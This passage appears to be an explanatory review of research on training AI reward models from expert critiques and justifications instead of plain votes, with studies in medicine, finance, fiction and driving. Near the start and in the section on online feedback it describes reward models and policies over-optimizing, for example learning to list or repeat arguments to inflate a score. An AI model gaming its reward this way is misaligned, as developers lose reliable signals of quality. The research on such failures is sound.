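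With a 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4.) Giving the bonus even for wrong verdicts resulted in 62.8 percent. The effect was larger on a policy trained with RM-NLHF, which won 52.3 percent of comparisons with a policy trained using a votes-only reward model and lost 39.4 percent, averaged over four AI judges. Its answers were shorter, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the result.

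The reward model over-optimized the bonus too. In an early version, the score counted only how many human arguments the critique covered, so the reward model learned to write many arguments. After the researchers added a penalty for arguments that matched no human argument, the reward model learned during long training runs to repeat the same argument, and its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the similarity model to check for repetition first.

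### Extending key points to pairs with votes only

MetaRM gives the whole critique one number, so it doesn't show what the critique got wrong. EnGRICH, a method from October 2026, keeps that detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, started with 12,000 pairs with human critiques, from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 pairs with votes only, on subjects from mathematics to creative writing. Training has four steps:

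1. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a list of key points that a sound critique of that pair should make.
2. A *rubric generator* learns to write such a list from the question and the two answers, without seeing the human critique.
3. A *verifier* learns to compare a critique with the list and label each key point as matched, missing or incorrect.
4. The reward model trains on all 60,000 pairs. For each pair, the rubric generator writes the key points and the verifier checks the reward model's critiques against them.

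The labels give each critique a score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where m is the number of matched key points, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. Suppose the list for the ibuprofen question has five key points: B states the bleeding risk, A omits it, A's dosing advice is unsafe for this patient, A spends too long on meals, and neither answer names a safer painkiller. A critique makes three of these points, doesn't mention the safer painkiller, and calls A's dosing advice sound. Its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had left out the dosing advice instead of getting it wrong, the score would be 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

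A misstatement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, which seems right for medical advice. However, the score covers only the key points on the list, so it wouldn't change if the critique also claimed that paracetamol is an antibiotic.

The reward has the same form as in RM-NLHF, but the bonus for a right verdict is λ times this score, so a critique can earn part of the bonus. The labels also help when every critique the model writes for a pair leads to the wrong verdict. All the rewards are then 0, so GRPO provides no training signal. EnGRICH picks one of the failed critiques and has the reward model try again, given the key points and labels but not the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the old one in training.

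The other 48,000 pairs have no human critiques, so the rubric generator might write poor key points for them. Training therefore rewards the generator when critiques with correct verdicts score higher on its key points than critiques with incorrect ones. On the 12,000 critiqued pairs, scores from its key points must also rank critiques much as scores from the human-derived key points do.

The table shows average accuracy on seven tests of reward models, for two starting models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

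| Training | Qwen3 4B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Votes, all 60,000 pairs | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Votes and consistency with human reasons, 12,000 pairs | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | **69.2** | **70.3** |

EnGRICH gained about 3 points over training on votes with both models. RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points with one model and lost 0.2 with the other. That casts some doubt on its earlier success, though Li, Wang and colleagues were running a competitor's method, with a third as many human critiques as its developers had used. For the smaller model, training on the 12,000 pairs with reasons worked about as well as training on five times as many votes. It's unclear how much the reasons contributed, because the researchers don't report training on the votes from those 12,000 pairs alone, which might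 have done nearly as well.

They also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time, using the 12-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of right verdicts whose critiques, according to GPT-5.5, didn't match the human critique closely enough.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Right verdict, unreliable critique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | **70.3** | **17.1** |
| No second attempt after failures | 69.3 | 19.9 |
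| No bonus for the critique | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| Key points used only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Rubric generator fixed after its initial training | 66.7 | 23.0 |

When the reward model used key points only on the pairs with human critiques, it was as accurate as with votes alone. The gain in accuracy therefore came from extending the key points to the other 48,000 pairs, and it disappeared if the rubric generator stopped learning. This is encouraging for a developer who can afford only a few critiques from pharmacists. However, most of the key points in training were a model's generalizations from human critiques, and only votes were used to correct them. If the rubric generator missed a drug interaction that the pharmacists had never written about, the votes on those pairs might not reveal it.

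The researchers repeated the training with human critiques for 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 pairs, keeping all 60,000 votes each time. Accuracy and critique quality improved with each increase. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the human critiques helped, because the votes stayed the same.

A small Qwen model also improved when trained with the critique-trained reward model. After 100 steps, the share of prompts it followed correctly on IFEval, which uses programs to check instructions such as word limits, rose from 84.8 to 87.1 percent. Training with a votes-only reward model lowered it to 83.7 percent. IFEval uses no AI judge, so the gain can't come from a judge's preferences.

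HelpSteer3 used human annotators, but only some of its tasks required professional knowledge, and language models both converted the critiques into key points and measured the quality of the results. These experiments show that human reasons can improve a general-purpose reward model, but not how well the method would work with a few hundred critiques from pharmacists, whose reasons might be harder for a language model to extract and generalize.

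### Collecting fresh critiques as the policy changes

All the human critiques so far concerned answers that existed before training began. As the policy improves, it writes new kinds of answers, with faults nobody has commented on. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore return to the expert during training. Their basic loop has three steps:

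1. Train the policy against the reward model until over-optimization, when the expert's own scores for its outputs start to fall.
2. Stop, and collect the expert's critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
3. Update the reward model with these critiques and continue training.

The experiments covered two tasks with no objectively right answer. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and was asked to plan the best first experiment that would fit into about a week. The proposals came from two training programs for researchers. In both tasks, the reward model was based on the same model as the policy.

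Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans, so no human expert took part. Each wrote a detailed critique of an output and then scored it from 0 to 100. Using a model as the expert made it possible to train the policy directly on the expert's scores for well over 100,000 stories, which is more than a human could score. That run raised the average score the expert gave stories by 39 points, and a similar run raised the average for research plans by 18 points.

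Ye and Benton measure every other method against these gains. The *performance gap recovered* is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

where each S is the expert's average score for a policy's outputs: after training with the method, before any training, and after training directly on the expert's scores. A method that raises the score for stories by 31 points recovers about 80 percent of the gap.

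| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without any expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques used to improve the policy's prompt | 0% | 25% |
| Critiques turned into a rubric in the reward model's prompt | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on fewer critiques | **about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer** | **100%, with 10 times fewer** |
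| Reward model fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

An expert sample is one output that the expert has judged, and the savings are relative to training directly on the expert's scores.

#### Critiques in the prompt

The expert model read ten outputs, along with its own critiques and the reward model's attempts at grading them, and wrote 10 or 20 candidate rubrics. The researchers kept the three that agreed best with the expert's scores on a separate set of outputs. They then trained the policy for 50 steps at a time and had the expert score 100 outputs after each round to check whether the scores had fallen. Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimization rather than writing critiques.

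For research plans, the rubrics were no better than the reward model's original prompt, which had recovered 39 percent of the gap. For stories, they helped a lot at first, but later updates added little. Showing the reward model complete examples of the expert's grading led to faster over-optimization than rubrics did, except when each story topic had its own examples. That version also recovered about 35 percent of the gap. Choosing outputs on which the reward model was uncertain or disagreed with the expert was no better than choosing at random.

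#### Critiques in the weights

Fine-tuning was much more effective. The researchers trained the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. They updated it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, since it was usually robust enough that they didn't need to watch for over-optimization. The smallest version for stories started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update.

Fresh critiques seem to have mattered. In one test, the researchers restarted the policy's training using reward models saved after different rounds of feedback. The policy fully recovered the gap with the reward models from the second and third rounds, but not with the one from the first, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories. The later reward models were also trained on more critiques in total, which could explain part of the difference. For research plans, further updates often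 did little to improve agreement with the expert.

To find out which part of the feedback was useful, Ye and Benton gave the reward model the expert's critique of a story and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique and trained the reward model on the rest. This recovered about 80 percent of the gap, whether or not the critiques included scores. They also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in the largest version. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps after every update.

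This is striking evidence for written feedback, but the two reward models differed in more than their data. The one trained on critiques wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the one trained on scores gave only a score. Some of the robustness could therefore come from writing an assessment rather than from training on critiques. A fairer test would add a reward model that also writes assessments but is rewarded only for matching the expert's scores. The experiment also included no reward model trained on votes, so it compares critiques only with scores.

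#### Predicting over-optimization

Ye and Benton also wanted to know in advance whether a reward model would be safe to train against. If each step of training makes an output more or less likely in proportion to the reward model's advantage A, the expert's average score should change by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}} \times A\right]$$

where η is the size of the step and R is the expert's score. Suppose the expert gives two stories 60 and 40. If the reward model gives the better one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, the average product is (60 − 40) / 2 = 10, and training should help. If the reward model reverses them, the result is −10.

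In practice, reward models that agreed better with the expert usually led to better policies. But the formula overestimated the gains, and often predicted an improvement while the expert's score was falling. This may be because some faults, such as incoherence or excessive length, can ruin a policy suddenly. Measuring the agreement well took around 1,000 expert samples, so a developer would probably still have to show the pharmacist new answers from time to time.

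#### A language model as the expert

The study's main limitation is that a stronger language model played the expert. It wrote its critique before its score, and the critique probably contained most of what determined the score. Lin and colleagues' study suggests that human experts may not be able to put their reasons into words so completely. They may also be less consistent than Opus 4.1, whose scores for the same story varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. The same model also graded the final policies, so the results show that a small model can learn a larger model's taste, but they don't show that anyone else would prefer the stories.

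Fine-tuning on about 20 times fewer samples would still require roughly 7,500 critiques. That is 750 hours of work at six minutes each, which is about how long He and colleagues found a vote with spoken reasons took. Fewer critiques may not be enough, because fine-tuning on a few at first made the reward model agree *less* with the expert. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data could differ considerably.

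### Votes with a reason from a list

A justification can be much shorter than a critique. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (July 2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues trained a car in a racing game on real human feedback, with reasons chosen from a fixed list. One person gave most of the feedback, and a second person later labeled the same clips. Neither was meant to represent a professional driver.

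The labeler watched two short clips from a simulator that the researchers had trained on recordings of the game. For each clip, the labeler first answered whether the car had stayed off the grass. If only one car had, that clip won automatically, for safety. If both had, the labeler chose the better clip for any other reason, such as speed, or called it a tie. The reason changed how strongly the vote counted in training:

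$$L = -\mu \log p - (1 - \mu) \log (1 - p)$$

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first clip wins. μ was 1 if that clip won for safety and 0.75 if it won for another reason. With μ at 0.75, the loss is lowest when the winner's reward is 1.1 points higher than the loser's. With μ at 1, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so safety influences the reward model more than speed does.

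After 500 comparisons, the car trained with reasons drove on the grass significantly less than the cars trained on votes alone (p = 0.004 against votes without ties and p = 0.02 against votes with ties). It was also more cautious and collected fewer points than the car trained on votes with ties (p = 0.006). Giving a reason added little time, as each comparison took an average of 7.9 seconds with a reason and 7.1 seconds with a plain vote.

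The car trained on the second labeler's answers never touched the grass. Of the comparisons both labelers answered, they disagreed on 2 percent of those that included an unsafe clip and 23 percent of the rest. When the researchers reversed 60 percent of the answers about safe clips, the car still avoided the grass. It stopped driving well once more than about 15 percent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

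In a harder version with potholes and other cars, each hazard had its own weight, so the researchers could make the car avoid one more carefully at the expense of another. Changing a weight sometimes had side effects. For example, lowering the weight for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

The pharmacist could label votes in the same way, choosing "safety" for the vote between A and B and "style" for a vote between two safe answers. Each label would take about a second, and the developer could then give the safety votes more weight. Unlike a critique, though, the label "safety" wouldn't show the reward model that the danger was bleeding.

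## Whether richer feedback captures experts' aims better than votes

Comments cost more expert time than votes, so a developer needs a reason to think they are worth it. The argument for them has four premises:

1. Votes miss things that experts care about.
2. Experts' comments contain those things.
3. Training on the comments preserves them.
4. Other experts then judge the trained model's answers to be better than those of a model trained on votes.

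The argument can fail at any step. A pharmacist might leave the real motive out of a comment, or the policy might learn the comment's tone but not its content. Comments could also be worth paying for if they conveyed the same information as votes in less time.

### What clinicians' votes leave out

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians' votes track safety. More than 736 clinicians compared answers by 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each one. They cast 26,804 votes and gave more than 376,000 ratings on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The ratings ran from −2 to +2, and a negative rating meant an answer was misleading or unsafe.

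For about 5,000 pairs, the researchers could compare a clinician's vote with the same clinician's ratings of both answers. The table shows the share of votes in which the clinician rated the preferred answer higher than, the same as, or lower than the other.

| Criterion | Higher (%) | Equal (%) | Lower (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy | 61.0 | 36.9 | 2.1 |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5 | 39.1 | 2.4 |
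| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7 | 41.3 | 4.0 |

In Elhassan and colleagues' study, clinicians chose the safer answer 93 percent of the time when the two answers differed in harmlessness, which is much better than the paper's title suggests. The paper emphasizes that the preferred answer was no safer than the other in 46 percent of votes, but nearly all of those were ties, and the preferred answer was less safe in only 4 percent of all votes. However, a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it generously on everything, including harmlessness.

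Ties on safety are still a problem for training. A clinician choosing between two equally safe answers has to vote on some other basis, such as clarity. The developer sees only the vote and can't tell whether it was based on safety, so the reward model learns from both kinds of vote in the same way.

The researchers also predicted the votes from different groups of features. They measured each prediction with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

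$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{model}}}{\ell_{\text{guess}}}$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gives to the actual votes. A value of 0 means that the features are no help, and 1 means that they predict every vote with certainty.

| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer or escalating the case | 0.0002 |
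| All of these | **0.731** |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain votes slightly better than safety does, but the two groups overlap heavily. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises the figure by only about 0.14, and doing the reverse raises it by about 0.18. Counting completeness as a surface feature is also odd. Answer A is incomplete because it omits the bleeding risk, so a pharmacist who votes against it for that reason is voting on safety.

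The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between a model's preference rank and how often clinicians rated it negatively for harmlessness. Rank 1 is the most preferred model, so the negative correlation means that more popular models tended to get negative ratings more often.

The paper's table doesn't support the figure in either direction. Across the 12 of 13 models it lists, rank and failure rate have a correlation of about +0.1, or +0.06 if the failure rates are also ranked. Adding the missing model could not bring the second correlation below about −0.17. The paper's main example is also weak. It contrasts the most popular model, which failed 18.0 percent of the time, with one that failed 7.2 percent of the time but was the second most popular.

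Comparisons between models are unreliable here because the models were given different cases. Some had to read electrocardiograms, where about 90 percent of answers were inaccurate or harmful, while others answered only text questions. The votes on individual pairs are better evidence because both answers in a pair were to the same question.

The study supports the premise that votes mix safety with other qualities, and gives little reason to think that clinicians vote for dangerous answers. It can't show that comments would work better than votes, because the clinicians' additional feedback was numerical scores on fixed criteria. The researchers also didn't train a model on any of it.

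*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found a similar mixture in models that answer questions about medical images. Training them with DPO on whole answers put little reward on medical phrases. When the preferred answers were reference texts, the models learned to reward the style of those texts. The paper's remedy is to reward only the spans that decide whether an answer is clinically correct. Those reference texts were not experts' choices between two outputs, so the finding is more about training on whole answers than about experts' votes.

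### How much experts can put into words

Comments can improve on votes only if experts can say at least some of what they care about. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They gathered 317 million judgments, including paper acceptances, code merges, prizes and upvotes, of 2.8 million texts in seven fields.

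For each task, they trained one model to predict the judgments from scores on written criteria and another from the criteria and the full text. They measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a chosen text above one that people didn't choose, so guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

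For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured 57 percent of the full model's gain over 0.5 (0.165 / 0.292). By field, the share was at least 85 percent in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85 percent in humor, creative writing and peer review.

Experts' choices were easier to capture than the crowd's. Prizes and editors' selections had the smallest gaps, and in creative writing the gap for best-of lists disappeared. That is encouraging for expert feedback, but language models derived the criteria from large numbers of labeled examples. The result shows what someone could write down, but experts may write down much less. When Lin and colleagues added nine experts' own stated criteria to a model, it matched their scores less often. The seven fields also did not include medicine.

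The full model may also miss qualities that experts value. If neither model can detect a quality, it doesn't count toward the gap, and the share looks too high.

Experts' comments usually agree with their votes. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a program that checks whether one text implies another recovered annotators' verdicts from their written reasons 81 to 88 percent of the time in six languages, but only 56 percent of the time in Yoruba. This agreement doesn't show that comments give a developer useful information beyond the vote, because "B is shorter" implies a vote for B as clearly as "B states the bleeding risk" does.

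*PRIMEAPE* also shows that mistaken reasons can be persuasive. When a language model judging the same material chose the wrong answer, human readers could infer its wrong verdict from 87 percent of its written reasons and the right verdict from 2 percent.

The evidence for this premise is mixed. In several fields, written criteria can capture most of what experts reward, but experts don't reliably give the useful criteria when asked.

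### What reaches the trained model

Even an accurate comment or edit can teach a model the wrong thing. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied edits to clinical notes that an AI system had drafted from doctor-patient conversations. They estimate that, across 30,000 such encounters, more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs didn't support.

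These additions may be correct but based on information the model didn't have, such as a laboratory result the doctor saw or a conversation with a colleague. Suppose the pharmacist knows from a phone call that the patient once had a stomach ulcer and adds this to the answer. A model trained to imitate the edited answer is given only the original question, so it learns to mention ulcers even when the question doesn't.

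Because real edits are private, the researchers tested this on artificial ones. Language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the summaries clinicians had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable. After training on the raw edits, models wrote summaries that were closer to the clinicians' by several measures but contained more unsupported content.

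The researchers then reversed every edit the inputs didn't support, and edits that reflected one clinician's personal style, and trained on the rest. This kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the invented content. Votes carry less risk of training the model to invent content, since voters can only choose between texts the model wrote from its own inputs.

Experiments with reward models are more encouraging. Human critiques modestly improved the models' verdicts in Wang and colleagues' RM-NLHF experiments and in Li and colleagues' EnGRICH. Ye and Benton's reward model trained on critiques was much more robust than one trained on scores alone, though they used a language model in place of a human expert.

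So training can preserve some of the information in comments if the developer filters them and rewards their content. Most of these results come from general annotators, simulated edits or model-written feedback.

### Critiques against votes in finance

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, compared critiques with votes as feedback on business briefs, which are short analyses of a company's finances, competitors or prospects. Professionals both gave the feedback and judged the results.

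Three chatbots answered 520 questions about publicly traded companies. Then 411 finance professionals reviewed the answers, ten questions each. For each question, a reviewer read the three answers side by side and voted for the best one on content, format and overall quality. The reviewer also wrote what was good about the preferred answer and what would improve it. This took less than five minutes per question and produced 3,853 critiques.

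A language model then revised the answers in two ways:

- **From critiques:** It received a summary of the reviewers' comments on that question, with instructions to keep what they had praised and apply their suggestions.
- **From votes:** It received the answers and the reviewers' choice of the best one, but none of their comments, and had to work out the improvements itself.

For the final test, the researchers chose the 50 questions on which reviewers had agreed most. They recruited 100 new professionals, who rated the original winning answer and its two revisions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. Each person rated the answers to five questions, for a total of 500 evaluations.

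| Version | Average rating | Questions on which it rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original winner | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised from critiques | **7.33** | **22** |
| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original (p ≤ 0.0012), but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.70). Ling and colleagues had expected the critiques to produce the better revision.

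The study is large enough to rule out a big advantage for critiques, but a moderate one is still possible. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.1 points, so the true difference probably lies within about a quarter of a point either way. A difference at the upper end of that range would be more than half the improvement from revising at all.

Critiques look better by the number of questions won, 22 to 10. If the two methods were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur only about 5 percent of the time. Since the averages are nearly the same, the revisions from votes presumably won by more when they won. In one case, the revision from votes cut a rambling answer of 1,643 words to 478, while the revision from critiques kept much of the irrelevant material.

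The critiques did best on a question about T-Mobile's profit margin. All nine reviewers had chosen the same answer, which gave the figures in a table. The new raters rated the original 5.7, the revision from votes 7.8 and the revision from critiques 8.3. One of them liked the revision from critiques because it explained what had changed T-Mobile's margin in particular.

Revision also hurt some good answers. Answers first rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while some of the weakest gained as many as 4. Ling and colleagues therefore recommend revising only weak answers. But part of this pattern is probably statistical. With about ten ratings per question, an unusually high score for an original was often partly luck, so its revision would tend to score lower even if it was just as good.

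### Why the critiques added so little

The critiques were short. Comments on what reviewers liked averaged 15 words and suggestions averaged 12, and about a third of the suggestions were blank or had at most five words. But for each question in the final test, the model combined the comments of at least eight reviewers, which would give it roughly 200 words. That is enough to convey several specific points, so the critiques' short length is at best part of the explanation.

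Another possibility is that the reviewers weren't expert enough. Ling and colleagues call them "semi-experts" because they regularly read or wrote business briefs but weren't necessarily specialists in accounting or valuation. The final ratings allow a rough check. Raters who said a question was relevant to their job gave the revisions from critiques 7.48 and those from votes 7.42, while other raters gave them 6.97 and 6.99. More relevant experience made almost no difference to the comparison, although having a relevant job is not the same as having deep expertise.

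The content of the comments is a more convincing explanation. In the first round of reviews, the most common requests were for better section headings (20 percent), summaries or tables (18 percent) and sources (13 percent). A capable language model could infer most of these without a finance professional's comments, either from the winning answer or from its training on business documents.

The instructions for the revision from votes strengthen this explanation. When revising the winning answer, the model was told to draw on outside knowledge and industry best practice and to preserve the answer's strengths. It was told to make a comparison with the winner only when revising the losing answers, which the final test left out. The votes mainly determined which answer to improve, and most of the improvements came from the model's general knowledge.

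Both methods also started from the answer the reviewers voted for, so the comparison is between votes with comments and votes with a model's own ideas. Ling and colleagues didn't test a plain instruction to improve the answer, so they can't tell how much the votes themselves contributed. In Scheurer and colleagues' work on summaries, about half of the improvement came from revising without feedback.

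The choice of questions probably favored votes too. When at least eight reviewers pick the same answer, the reason is often obvious enough for a model to infer. Comments should be more useful when experts disagree, because a split vote gives the model little information.

Finally, the raters may not have noticed improvements in accuracy. They took a median of 21 minutes for five questions, or about four minutes per question to read and rate three analyses. Few could have checked the figures in that time. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that showing answers side by side may draw attention to how the answers look. If a critique had corrected a wrong profit figure, the answer might not have scored any higher for it.

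This suggests that the pharmacist's comments are most valuable when they contain something the model lacks or wouldn't apply without prompting. A current model could probably predict that an answer about ibuprofen and warfarin should mention bleeding, but it couldn't predict that the local hospital requires patients on warfarin to phone its clinic before taking any new painkiller.

In the study, professionals rated the two kinds of revised answers about equally. The researchers did not train a model on these revisions. Training might enlarge or erase any difference between them, since the model would have to apply what it learned to new questions.

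### Comparisons of trained models

The study by CH-Wang and colleagues comes closest to comparing trained models at equal human time. Marking spans took only slightly longer than voting, and people rated the resulting model higher. But the paper doesn't describe its judges or annotators as domain experts, and something other than the marks may have caused part of the gain.

In the robotics paper *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had users teach a robot arm either by comparing two movements or by watching one and commenting on it, for instance "move farther from the stove". Their method represents movements and comments as lists of numbers in the same space. Adding a comment's numbers to a movement's numbers represents an imaginary improved movement, which the reward model learns to score higher than the original.

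The reward model also learns that the requested change matters more than other changes the user could have asked for. Users rated the robots that learned from comments 23.9 percent higher on average, and teaching these robots was 11.3 percent more time-efficient. But the users who judged the results had also given the feedback, so they knew what they had asked for. They were teaching personal preferences about a kitchen task, which need no professional knowledge.

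*LILO* (2025) tried to estimate how many votes one comment is worth. It used written feedback to guide a search for the best option, in experiments where the true objective was known. A single statement could do better than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, especially early in the search. The paper also warns that it is hard to equate the effort of writing a statement with that of making a comparison.

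Chakrabarty and colleagues used professional writers as judges in their experiments on edited prose, but did not test a competing system trained on those writers' votes.

No published study appears to have trained one model on domain experts' comments and another on votes that took the same amount of expert time, then had other experts judge the two, so the fourth premise remains untested for domain experts. The finance study gives some reason to doubt it, though CH-Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism.

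A related comparison is missing in medicine. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, looked for studies that compare training labels from clinicians with those from AI judges while holding everything else constant. They found none that tested the resulting models on independent clinical measures.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

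Abou Mrad and colleagues describe how to run the comparison missing from their study. The two models should have the same starting model, cases, number of labels, training methods, computing power and evaluation. Most of these conditions also apply to comparing comments with votes, but two need to change.

The number of labels should vary, because the developer is trying to save expert time. At the speeds in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, a pharmacist with four hours could vote on 34 pairs of answers or mark 32. But in He and colleagues' study, a vote with spoken reasons took about six times as long as a vote alone. The advantage of one form over the other could easily depend on this ratio, so the study has to measure how long its own experts take, including reading time.

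Votes and comments enter training differently, so the training methods can't be identical either. But the developer can turn both into pairs of answers, train on them with the same algorithm, and spend equal effort tuning each version. Training two more versions would show where any advantage comes from.

| Version | What pharmacists provide | Preferred answer in each training pair |
|---|---|---|
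| Votes | Votes | The winner of the vote |
| Comments | Suggestions | A revision that follows the suggestion |
| Guessed reasons | Votes | A revision that follows a model's guess at the reason |
| Revision alone | Nothing | A revision without any feedback |

If the version with comments beats revision alone, the pharmacists' input helped. If it also beats the version with guessed reasons, writing the reasons down was worth the time. The finance result suggests this second difference could be small.

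The model that writes the revisions needs the same information in every version of the experiment. If it could look up drug interactions only in the version with comments, the experiment would partly measure the value of the lookup. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) shows how much a model's information can matter. A strong model criticized the actions of smaller ones, which then trained on the critiques. Removing the critic's private information about the task, such as the correct actions, lowered the trained models' success by 7.5 percent on average. Replacing its detailed instructions with minimal ones had much less effect.

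The developer should assign pharmacists to the versions at random, so that the most careful ones don't all write comments. A different group should then judge the answers without knowing which version produced them. The test questions should not have been used during development. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that even a sealed set stops being independent once its results guide revisions.

Language models would be poor substitutes for these judges. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs could barely tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. A missing fact is also the fault in answer A. In another evaluation they cite, AI judges passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

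Asking the pharmacists only which answer they prefer would also be a mistake. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study often chose between answers they considered equally safe, so a simple vote could favor the clearer model and miss a difference in rare dangerous errors. The judges should record such errors separately, and the developer should decide beforehand how many are acceptable.

If pharmacists truly prefer the comment-trained model's answers 60 percent of the time, the test would need about 190 independent judgments to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. A preference of 55 percent would require about 780. Several judgments by one pharmacist aren't fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. The developer should also train each version more than once, since Ye and Benton found that training runs with identical data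 could differ considerably.
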